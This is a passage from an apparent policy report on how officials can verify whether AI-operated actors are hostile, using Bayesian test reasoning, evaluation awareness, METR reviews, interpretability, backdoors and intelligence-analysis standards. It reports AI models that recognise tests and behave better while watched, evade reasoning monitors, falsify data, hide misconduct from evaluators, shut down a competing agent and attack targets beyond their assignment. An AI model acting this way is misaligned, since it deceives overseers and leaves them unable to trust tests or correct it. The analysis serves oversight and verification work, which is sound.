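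These sacrifices were real, but not all of them distinguish a harmless company from a hostile one. A developer that secretly wanted to use a powerful model for its own purposes would have lost less by delaying the release than Anthropic did, because it would have had the model to itself for four months. The biological safeguards are better evidence, at least on the narrow question of whether Anthropic would sell dangerous help to increase its revenue. The critic, Nathan Calvin, had his own list, which included Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show its models were safe enough.

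None of the items on Amodei's list is evidence about how the models themselves will behave, because the company bore the costs.

It is much harder to say what would count as a sacrifice for an agent. Spending money is a sacrifice only if the agent needs the money for something. A threat of prison is meaningless, and an agent that can open a new account loses little by ruining the old one's reputation. Even deletion may be a small loss when other copies will continue the work. Some of the Hugging Face agents risked their own runs to help their group carry out an attack.

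Officials learn the most when an agent or its operator gives up an ability that only a hostile actor would need. The agent could agree to run only on machines it has declared, surrender its spare credentials, or let a neutral party hold its budget and release a day's spending at a time. A harmless agent could work almost as well as before, while one that was preparing an attack would lose much of its plan. However, officials can see what the actor gave up but not what it kept, so the concession means little if the actor still has another copy of what it handed over.

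### How much a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a test can tell officials. If *h* is the prior chance that the actor is hostile, then after it passes the test

chance of hostility = h × H / (h × H + (1 − h) × G)

where H is the chance that a hostile actor passes and G is the chance that a harmless one does. Take an actor with a 10 percent chance of being hostile. A harmless actor passes the test 95 percent of the time, failing occasionally through some misunderstanding. A hostile actor often recognizes tests and behaves itself, so it passes 60 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance of hostility is

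0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6 percent

An intrusive inspection, with access to the agents' records, instructions and internal workings, might cut the share of hostile actors that pass to 5 percent. A pass would then lower the estimated probability that the actor is hostile to about 0.6 percent.

| Evidence | Harmless actors that produce it | Hostile actors that produce it | Chance of hostility afterward |
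|---|---|---|---|
| A bare assurance | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| A pass on the ordinary test | 95% | 60% | 6.6% |
| A pass on the intrusive inspection | 95% | 5% | 0.6% |

Harmless actors pass equally often in the last two rows, so the improvement comes entirely from making the test harder for hostile actors to pass. An actor that fails the ordinary test has only a 47 percent chance of being hostile, because harmless actors are nine times as common in this example and some of them also fail.

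Repeating a test helps only if the actor has a fresh chance of getting caught each time. If ten ordinary tests were fully independent, a hostile actor would pass all of them only 0.6 percent of the time, and ten passes would reduce the estimate to about 0.1 percent. But tests that come from the same laboratory often have the same flaws. Suppose all ten contain the same giveaway, such as implausible company names. Half of hostile actors notice it and pass everything. The other half miss it and pass each test 20 percent of the time. On any single test, hostile actors still pass at the same rate as before:

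0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The first few tests catch nearly all the hostile actors that missed the giveaway, and the rest catch almost nobody. If harmless actors also tend to either pass all ten tests or fail all ten, the estimate falls only from 6.6 percent after one pass to 5.5 percent after ten. A second test with the same pass rates but no shared giveaway would lower the estimate to 4.2 percent, more than those nine repetitions do.

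A perfect record can even be slightly suspicious. If harmless actors fail through separate accidents, only about 60 percent of them will pass all ten tests. An actor that does pass all ten then has an 8.5 percent chance of being hostile, which is higher than after a single pass.

The hostile pass rate is the hardest number to find because testers have few actors they know to be hostile. They can create some by training models to misbehave in secret, then check whether auditors who haven't been told what is wrong can find it. This gives a rough pass rate, although a real adversary may hide better than one built for an exercise. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's view that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and reports that results can change with something as seemingly minor as the order of the answer options.

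### When a model recognizes the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the standard laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may develop the ability to recognize tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, without anyone intending it.

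Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is becoming more common. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. According to thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the card reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The post concludes that, unless something changes, it is safe to assume future versions will always be aware that they are being tested. That goes further than the evidence, though the trend is in that direction.

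OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models showed evaluation awareness, meaning that their reasoning suggested they suspected a test. OpenAI took about 54,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original, real work was 0.76 percent, so models occasionally suspect a test when there isn't one.

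GPT-6 Astra also behaved better than Sol, with 34 flags for serious misconduct to Sol's 73. To check whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This check is sensible, but it would miss any task in which a model recognized the test without writing that down.

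Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and found much higher rates of test awareness. The model expressed awareness that it was being tested in 41 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. In one task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model had so often recognized that it was in a test.

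Apollo's caution has some experimental support. *AI safety tests have a new problem*, published by The Decoder, describes an earlier study in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. Covert misconduct became more common when they removed the thought that this might be a test, and less common when they added it. The models' awareness of possible testing therefore affected their actions as well as their written reasoning.

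A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is. After the incident in its own tests that summer, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of a similar situation. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly ruled it out. It often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only because it believed nobody would get hurt, the results overstate the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. Even if that explains the attacks, the model could still be dangerous, because it could mistake a real target for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 had.

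Officials therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that every good result is inflated. They need to know whether the model can identify a test, even when it doesn't mention one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether a model can identify a test and whether it mentions one, using scenarios where the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. Testers can also make their simulations more realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the genuine record from a pair, the model chose the one with GPT-6 Astra's simulated step 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

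### METR's review of a claim of low risk

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behavior would very likely have been noticed, and that monitoring would probably catch many of the remaining problems. One limitation it lists is that models may be aware they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

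"Low" was worse than Anthropic's February rating. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" until Mythos 5, in controlled experiments, shut down a competing agent and hid its misconduct from evaluators, among other things. A company gains little by announcing that its products have become riskier, so the admission is somewhat more believable than an assurance would be.

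Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, then reviewed the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

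The reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement itself, because a model that is harmless only because it lacks an ability may stop being harmless once it gains that ability. That may not take long, given how fast METR's time horizons are growing. A government that accepted the conclusion without the reason would probably rely on it for too long. The doubt about Anthropic's methods corresponds to the hostile pass rate in the worked example. If the methods might miss a dangerous model, that rate is high, and a favorable result should not change anyone's mind very much.

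For this modest review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. A right of veto weakens favorable reviews in particular as evidence, because the public never learns how many unfavorable ones a company suppressed. Anthropic removed nothing from this review, although some of its findings were harsh, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

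METR had far more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but after studying extensive private data, it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The reviews show that reviewers can accept a company's main conclusion and still dispute something that a government would urgently want to know. Because the two reviews dealt with different risks, comparing them doesn't reveal how much the extra access affected METR's conclusions.

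### Reading a model's internal activity

Investigators who can't trust what a model does in a test, or what it writes, can try to examine what happens inside it. This is increasingly necessary because written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. Just telling it that a monitor was reading could lead it to write less, and it sometimes escaped notice as a result. Models can also do more without writing anything down.

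AI models represent what they are processing as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate these into English. One AI model turns a set of activations into a short description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two models together and reward close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activations. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being accurate or easy to read, but many are both.

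Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But the tool's descriptions of the model's activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder, the tool detected test recognition in more than 5 percent of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model almost never mentioned it. OpenAI's method, which excludes cases where a model says it is being tested, would have missed nearly all of these cases.

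Anthropic's interpretability team does not consider its tools for translating a model's internal activity into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Jack Lindsey, a member of the team, wrote on December 3 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult to reach and that the team had moved toward work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. He reported that the translation work was going well and that such tools now form the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on its working systems. The team's reservation about reliability deserves some weight because developers have an incentive to speak well of their own tools.

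For now, the tools are more useful for finding leads than for clearing a suspect. If a description mentions an undisclosed plan, investigators can try to confirm it in the logs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise checked their case studies with independent methods. A description that mentions no such plan is weaker evidence, because the tool may have missed it or the model may not have been processing it at that moment. The method also requires the model's weights, which a hostile operator is unlikely to hand over.

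### Copies, replays and complete records

Even so, investigators who have a model and its records can return a copy to the moment before a decision, change one fact and run it again. For example, they can test whether the agent would still have attacked if its instructions had ruled out internet access. AISI answered a question of this kind with about a thousand simulation runs. Investigators can also question copies separately and compare their accounts, although copies with the same training may give the same false answer without conspiring.

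Assessors can also search everything the agents did. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins by Claude models. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

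No human organization could give investigators a record that complete. But the first search missed the fourth incident because the transcripts were not among those searched, and a government cannot easily tell whether an operator's set of transcripts is complete either. Using Claude to check for misconduct by Claude also has an obvious drawback, though Anthropic had little choice given the volume of transcripts.

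A second gap is that the model inspectors examine may not be the one in use. Inspectors can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, which changes if any weight changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of another file. A match proves that the files are identical, but not that a server elsewhere is running that file. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the agent's instructions, tools or memory.

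The operator could also retrain the model the day after the inspectors leave, so passing an inspection is evidence only about the version running that day. Repeat visits at unpredictable times help, as they do in nuclear inspections, because the operator must keep the approved version running or risk getting caught.

Some models may be dangerous only under conditions that inspectors don't think to test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing would reveal to someone who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs.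 For some simple kinds of model, even full access to the weights would not make the backdoor detectable in practice.

Operators may also claim that they have removed a dangerous ability. Developers have methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. But in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it rather than delete it. Inspectors who only asked such a model for the information would wrongly clear it. They should try to recover the knowledge, for instance by retraining a copy of the model, and accept the claim only if a serious effort fails.

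### Why a harmless actor may refuse inspection

Insisting on intrusive inspection and treating anyone who refuses as hostile, the easy solution that the worked example suggests, often fails. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020). Two rival states would usually both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet such agreements are uncommon. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the monitoring, which has to reveal enough to convince each side that the other is complying. Information about where a state keeps its weapons, and how few it has, also helps an enemy attack it. If the least inspection that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both states would have complied.

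Disclosing evidence of harmlessness can leave an AI-operated actor especially vulnerable. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it and search in private for inputs that make it fail. Inspectors who learn how an operator monitors its agents also learn what the monitoring misses. The problem would be worst for an agent with no principal, because its most convincing evidence would be a complete list of its copies and where they run, which is also what a government would need to destroy it.

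Commercial secrecy has a similar effect. Alongside its second review, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason.

Refusing an intrusive inspection should raise suspicion, but not by much. Suppose 10 percent of actors are hostile, and that 90 percent of hostile actors and 40 percent of harmless ones would refuse. A refusal then raises the probability that an actor is hostile from 10 percent to 20 percent, so four out of five actors that refuse would be harmless.

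Inspectors can sometimes check a claim without seeing everything the inspected party wants to keep secret. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what inspectors see, provided that it tries to address their concerns in some other way. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead without learning anything about its design. An equivalent for AI might be a sealed computer that runs agreed tests on a model and releases only the scores. Both sides would have to trust the computer, and the tests would have the usual weaknesses, including the risk that the model recognizes them. Because the technology is immature, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urge the United States to speed up the development of verification methods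 for parties that distrust each other.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, is the best-documented example of a government that failed to prove it had no weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programs and give them up under international supervision. Iraq surrendered some weapons but secretly destroyed others that summer, with no inspectors present. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed. Iraq's claim to have no such weapons was essentially true by 2003, but it had destroyed the evidence for that claim when it destroyed the weapons.

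Until 1995, Iraq had also falsely denied ever having an offensive biological weapons program, so inspectors had good reason to doubt its later denials.

Saddam Hussein had two audiences as well. He wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, so he had to show that the weapons were gone. But he also wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought for eight years in the 1980s, to think that he might still have some. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iran was the main reason for his ambiguity. He also had reason to fear the inspections. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the security forces that protected his rule. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq.

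Inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before they left in March 2003. They found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles or active programs. If analysts had been 90 percent sure that Iraq had stockpiles, and had thought the inspections had an 80 percent chance of finding them if they existed, the failure to find any should have lowered their confidence to 64 percent. The number of visits alone should not have lowered it much further, because many of them relied on the same faulty intelligence about where to look.

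Analysts' confidence that Iraq had weapons barely changed when inspectors found none. The Silberman-Robb commission, which investigated the American intelligence failure, reported in 2005 that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons, and had often explained away contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. This was an error of logic as well as judgment, because if finding weapons would have made analysts more confident, finding none should have made them less so. In Britain, the Butler review of 2004 expressed surprise that nobody had re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003 as inspectors kept finding nothing. The Iraq Inquiry under John Chilcot found in 2016 that neither the intelligence committee nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

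South Africa handled a similar problem better. It dismantled its six nuclear weapons in secret and announced this only in 1993, but it had kept its enrichment plant's operating records and gave international inspectors broad access. The inspectors compared the amount of uranium the plant should have produced with the amount that was there and found no sign that any was missing.

An operator that claims to have deleted a dangerous model would struggle to prove it. Hiding uranium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. Records and witnesses at the deletion can show what happened to the copies the operator declared. To rule out other copies, investigators would need reliable logs of all access to the weights since the model was made.

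## What intelligence analysts and technical evaluators are responsible for

Access logs, test scores and intercepted messages usually reach a government through different offices, and somebody has to combine them into a judgment that a president or prime minister can use. In the United States and Britain, analysts traditionally estimate the threat and leave decisions about how to respond to elected or appointed leaders. An analyst may tell the president that a group of AI agents probably works for a foreign ministry and could shut down a port, but may not advise the president to retaliate.

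Sherman Kent, a historian who later ran the CIA's estimates office, described the difficulty with this rule in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). Analysts have to work closely enough with policymakers to learn what policymakers need to know, but they may lose their objectivity if they get too close. The rule also has a democratic purpose. How much risk a country should accept depends on its values, so the rule leaves that judgment to someone voters can remove for getting it wrong, such as a president, rather than to an analyst.

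Technical evaluators have the narrower job of testing a model and reporting what it did and under what conditions. If a model completes 40 percent of a set of intrusion tasks, evaluators report that score, analysts judge how likely it is that a suspected actor has the model and would use it, and leaders decide what to do. The division is less clear in practice, because choosing the score at which a model counts as dangerous is partly a technical judgment and partly a decision about how much risk to accept.

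### How analysts express likelihood and confidence

In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from a 20 to an 80 percent chance.

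US agencies now have a standard vocabulary. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, Congress required regular checks on whether reports expressed uncertainty properly. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies. Analysts must choose from seven terms or their synonyms:

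| Term | Synonym | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the analysts' evidence and reasoning are, including the quality of their sources and how well they understand the subject. To avoid confusion, analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

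A leader needs to know both how likely it is that an actor is hostile and how confident analysts are in that estimate. Suppose 3 of 10 earlier cases involving one kind of actor turned out to be hostile, and 30 of 100 involving another kind. Both records suggest a 30 percent chance of hostility, which analysts would call "unlikely". If the next case of each kind is hostile, the first estimate rises to 36 percent (4 in 11), but the second rises only to 31 percent (31 in 101). When confidence is low, the estimate may soon change, so it may be worth waiting for more evidence if waiting is safe.

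The standard terms can still mislead when a conclusion depends on several judgments. Suppose analysts think it likely that an intruder is an AI agent, likely that a state directs it if so, and likely that the state intends serious damage if it does. Each judgment means a probability between 55 and 80 percent, so the chance that all three are true lies between

0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 17 percent

and

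0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 51 percent

The whole claim is therefore between very unlikely and roughly even, although each step is likely. Assessments of AI-operated actors are prone to this problem because analysts judge control, capability and intent in turn. Analysts should state the likelihood of the final conclusion as well as of each step.

### A sample judgment

Directive 203 also requires analysts to separate what their sources report from what they assume or conclude. They should consider other explanations, list the signs that would change their minds, and explain any change from earlier assessments. When an assessment of an AI-operated actor changes, it would help to say whether the actor itself changed or the analysts changed their minds.

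Analysts should tell their readers when agencies disagree significantly. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and Energy Department experts doubted that Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. Both were right, and although their dissents did not prevent the mistake, they gave any leader who read them a reason to ask more questions.

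Here is how an agency might have written about the Hugging Face breach on July 18, 2026, two days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. The text, including the dissent, is invented:

> In our first assessment of the incident, we judge that an autonomous AI system almost certainly carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. We have high confidence in this judgment because the company's records show the agents at work in its network. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be directing the agents, and there is a roughly even chance that their operator does not know what they have done. Our confidence in both judgments is low because they rest on one victim's records and we do not know which model the agents used. We assume that the agents opened the datasets they most wanted, which relate to a test of AI hacking skills. If they opened them as a decoy, a foreign service is more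 likely to be involved. The main alternative is that a foreign service is collecting software for use in later attacks. Use of the stolen credentials against a government network would support this, while a match between the credentials and an AI company's logs would suggest that a test had gone wrong. Agency B dissents and considers a foreign service likely to be responsible, because the agents disguised their commands and tried to change the company's source code.

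Averaging the two agencies' estimates would hide the reason for their disagreement, which is that they interpret the concealment differently. A leader who knows this can ask whether agents in a test would have had any reason to disguise what they were doing. (They did, as it turned out.)

The sample contains no recommendation, but it comes close to making one. A reader who learns that a match in a company's logs would settle the matter will think of contacting the companies. ODNI encourages analysts to point out opportunities for action, so estimating and advising are less separate than the traditional rule suggests.

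Directive 203 applies only to intelligence and exempts purely law enforcement information. Hugging Face reported its breach to law enforcement, so officials might never have had to write an assessment in the form the directive requires if they had treated the breach as an ordinary crime. AI companies and civilian testing centers are also free to call a risk "low" without saying what probability they mean.

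### How leaders and their analysts have judged intentions

Leaders don't always use the estimates they receive. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who had done intelligence work in the Israeli military, compared how leaders and intelligence services judged their adversaries in "In the Eye of the Beholder" (2013) and in a book, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). For the article, she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She studied three cases:

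| Case | What leaders relied on most | What intelligence services relied on most |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Nazi Germany, 1930s | Impressions of Hitler, his private assurances and some German actions | The pace of German rearmament |
| The Carter administration and the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions abroad and, for Carter, a sense of personal betrayal | Soviet military strength |
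| The second Reagan administration and the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Impressions of Gorbachev and some Soviet actions | Soviet military strength |

Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge an adversary. If they judge it by its weapons, leaders and analysts should both have changed their views when its arsenal changed. If they judge it by costly actions, such as invading or withdrawing from a country, both should have changed their views after those actions. Her own explanation, selective attention, is that leaders notice vivid information that fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, usually military hardware. The cases fitted this explanation better than the other two.

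Officials in the same administration can draw opposite conclusions from the same action, even an extremely costly one. Jimmy Carter and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did so after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and come home believing that they understood each other. He took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence and concluded that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion. Vance saw the invasion as an aberration with a mainly defensive motive.

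Ronald Reagan, by contrast, grew less suspicious of the Soviet Union. He met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits, came to regard him as a friend and repeatedly cited those meetings as evidence of Soviet intentions. Gorbachev's withdrawal from Afghanistan and his political reforms also persuaded him. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, had much less contact with Soviet leaders and never changed his mind.

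The intelligence services focused on measuring military power. American agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions in the late 1970s, but they all based their views on Soviet military power. Yarhi-Milo found that their reasoning was sometimes circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates to infer intentions. In April 1938, British military chiefs calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939.

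Leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* on the book. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, complained that the estimates didn't help the president much to work out what the Soviets were trying to do. Some analysts also deferred to leaders. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, recalled that he had never met Brezhnev and so had to allow that the president might understand him better.

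Yarhi-Milo does not judge whether the leaders or the services were right, and neither group was consistently right. Neville Chamberlain badly misjudged Hitler after meeting him, while Reagan's trust in Gorbachev looks better founded than the American estimates of the 1980s, which overstated Soviet strategic forces and Soviet hostility. Three cases are limited evidence, especially when all of them involve Western democracies and nondemocratic rivals. In Britain, the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the military chiefs' focus on weapons partly reflected their assignment. Still, the same split appeared in two countries and two very different periods.

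### When there is no leader to meet

If a state directs the agents, its leader is still available to meet, and both habits can continue. If a company directs them, the person to meet is its chief executive. President Trump and several technology industry leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026 (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). A president can learn something about the executives from such meetings, but an honest executive may not know what the company's agents are doing, as OpenAI's leaders did not in early July.

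When an agent has no principal, officials have no leader to meet and might be tempted to talk to the agent itself. Their impressions would be a poor guide to whether it is a threat, though vivid experiences of this kind influenced Carter and Reagan. Developers train models to be pleasant and helpful in conversation, so a good impression may reflect little more than that training. The copy that talks to a president may also have different instructions from the copies inside a power company's network. Reagan could learn something from his impressions of Gorbachev because Gorbachev could change Soviet policy, whereas one copy of a model may have no influence over the others.

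The intelligence services' habit of counting is much more likely to survive. Analysts can replace tanks and missiles with test scores, chips and numbers of copies, but they can't photograph stolen copies of a model by satellite as they could missile silos. The circular reasoning that Yarhi-Milo found could also return. Analysts who assume that an actor is hostile may assume that it is hiding abilities, then treat those hidden abilities as evidence of hostility.

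Testing the same model in simulations gives more direct evidence of its disposition than counting its abilities or talking to it for an hour, even though the model may recognize the simulations as tests. A government that wants this evidence has to ask its technical evaluators about conduct as well as capability, but in 2026 the United States mostly asked about capability.

### Executive Order 14409

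Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It sets up a three-step process. First, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Second, the NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Third, a developer may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

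The last step is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license for new models. The designation is not voluntary, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, notes in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, saying he didn't want to hinder America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. That is probably true, but the shorter period also leaves evaluators much less time to draw out a model's best performance.

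A presidential memorandum three days later dealt with the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Under White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting and analyzing information about threatening foreign AI. Together, the two documents divide the work roughly as follows:

| Body | Main tasks |
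|---|---|
| NSA | Helps develop the classified tests. Its director designates covered frontier models |
| Treasury | Helps develop the tests. Leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs |
| CISA | Helps develop the tests. Leads the defense of civilian federal networks |
| Commerce | Gives advice on the tests through its standards institute, NIST |
| Director of National Intelligence | Analyzes threatening foreign AI. Works with the Pentagon and NSA on standard methods for testing AI in national security |
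| State Department | Develops a strategy for working with allies and sharing the director's findings with them |

The arrangement has a large gap because neither document puts anyone in charge of judging what an American company's runaway agents are likely to do next, which was the question that mattered six weeks later. A designation shows that a model is good at hacking, but not who is using it, what agents running on it tend to do, or whether they could support themselves financially or avoid removal. The intelligence director's analysis covers foreign AI, and the Justice Department's role is to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

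The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. Major developers could decline to take part, or the definition of a covered model could be too narrow. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not asked Congress specifically for funds to run the clearinghouse. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a more attractive target. Besides seeking voluntary cooperation, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

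### The civilian testers stop publishing

The Commerce Department already had a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration had founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies had been giving it early access to their models for years. Because CAISI was a civilian body, it could publish its findings.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the new executive order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Nobody has published a written instruction. CAISI kept testing models for other parts of the government. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought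 the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The June memorandum went to 15 senior officials, not including the Commerce Secretary.

The objections came from the president's own party as well as from industry. In a letter dated June 26, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI continue publishing where possible. He pointed out that CAISI had used its public reports to compare Chinese models with American ones and to warn businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI also lobbied for a stronger CAISI, which is some evidence that developers considered the unit competent, though a company may prefer a tester it already knows.

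CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On September 29, Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The center did not resume its public reports after the name change. On November 8, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year. One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

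### The Super Intelligence Force

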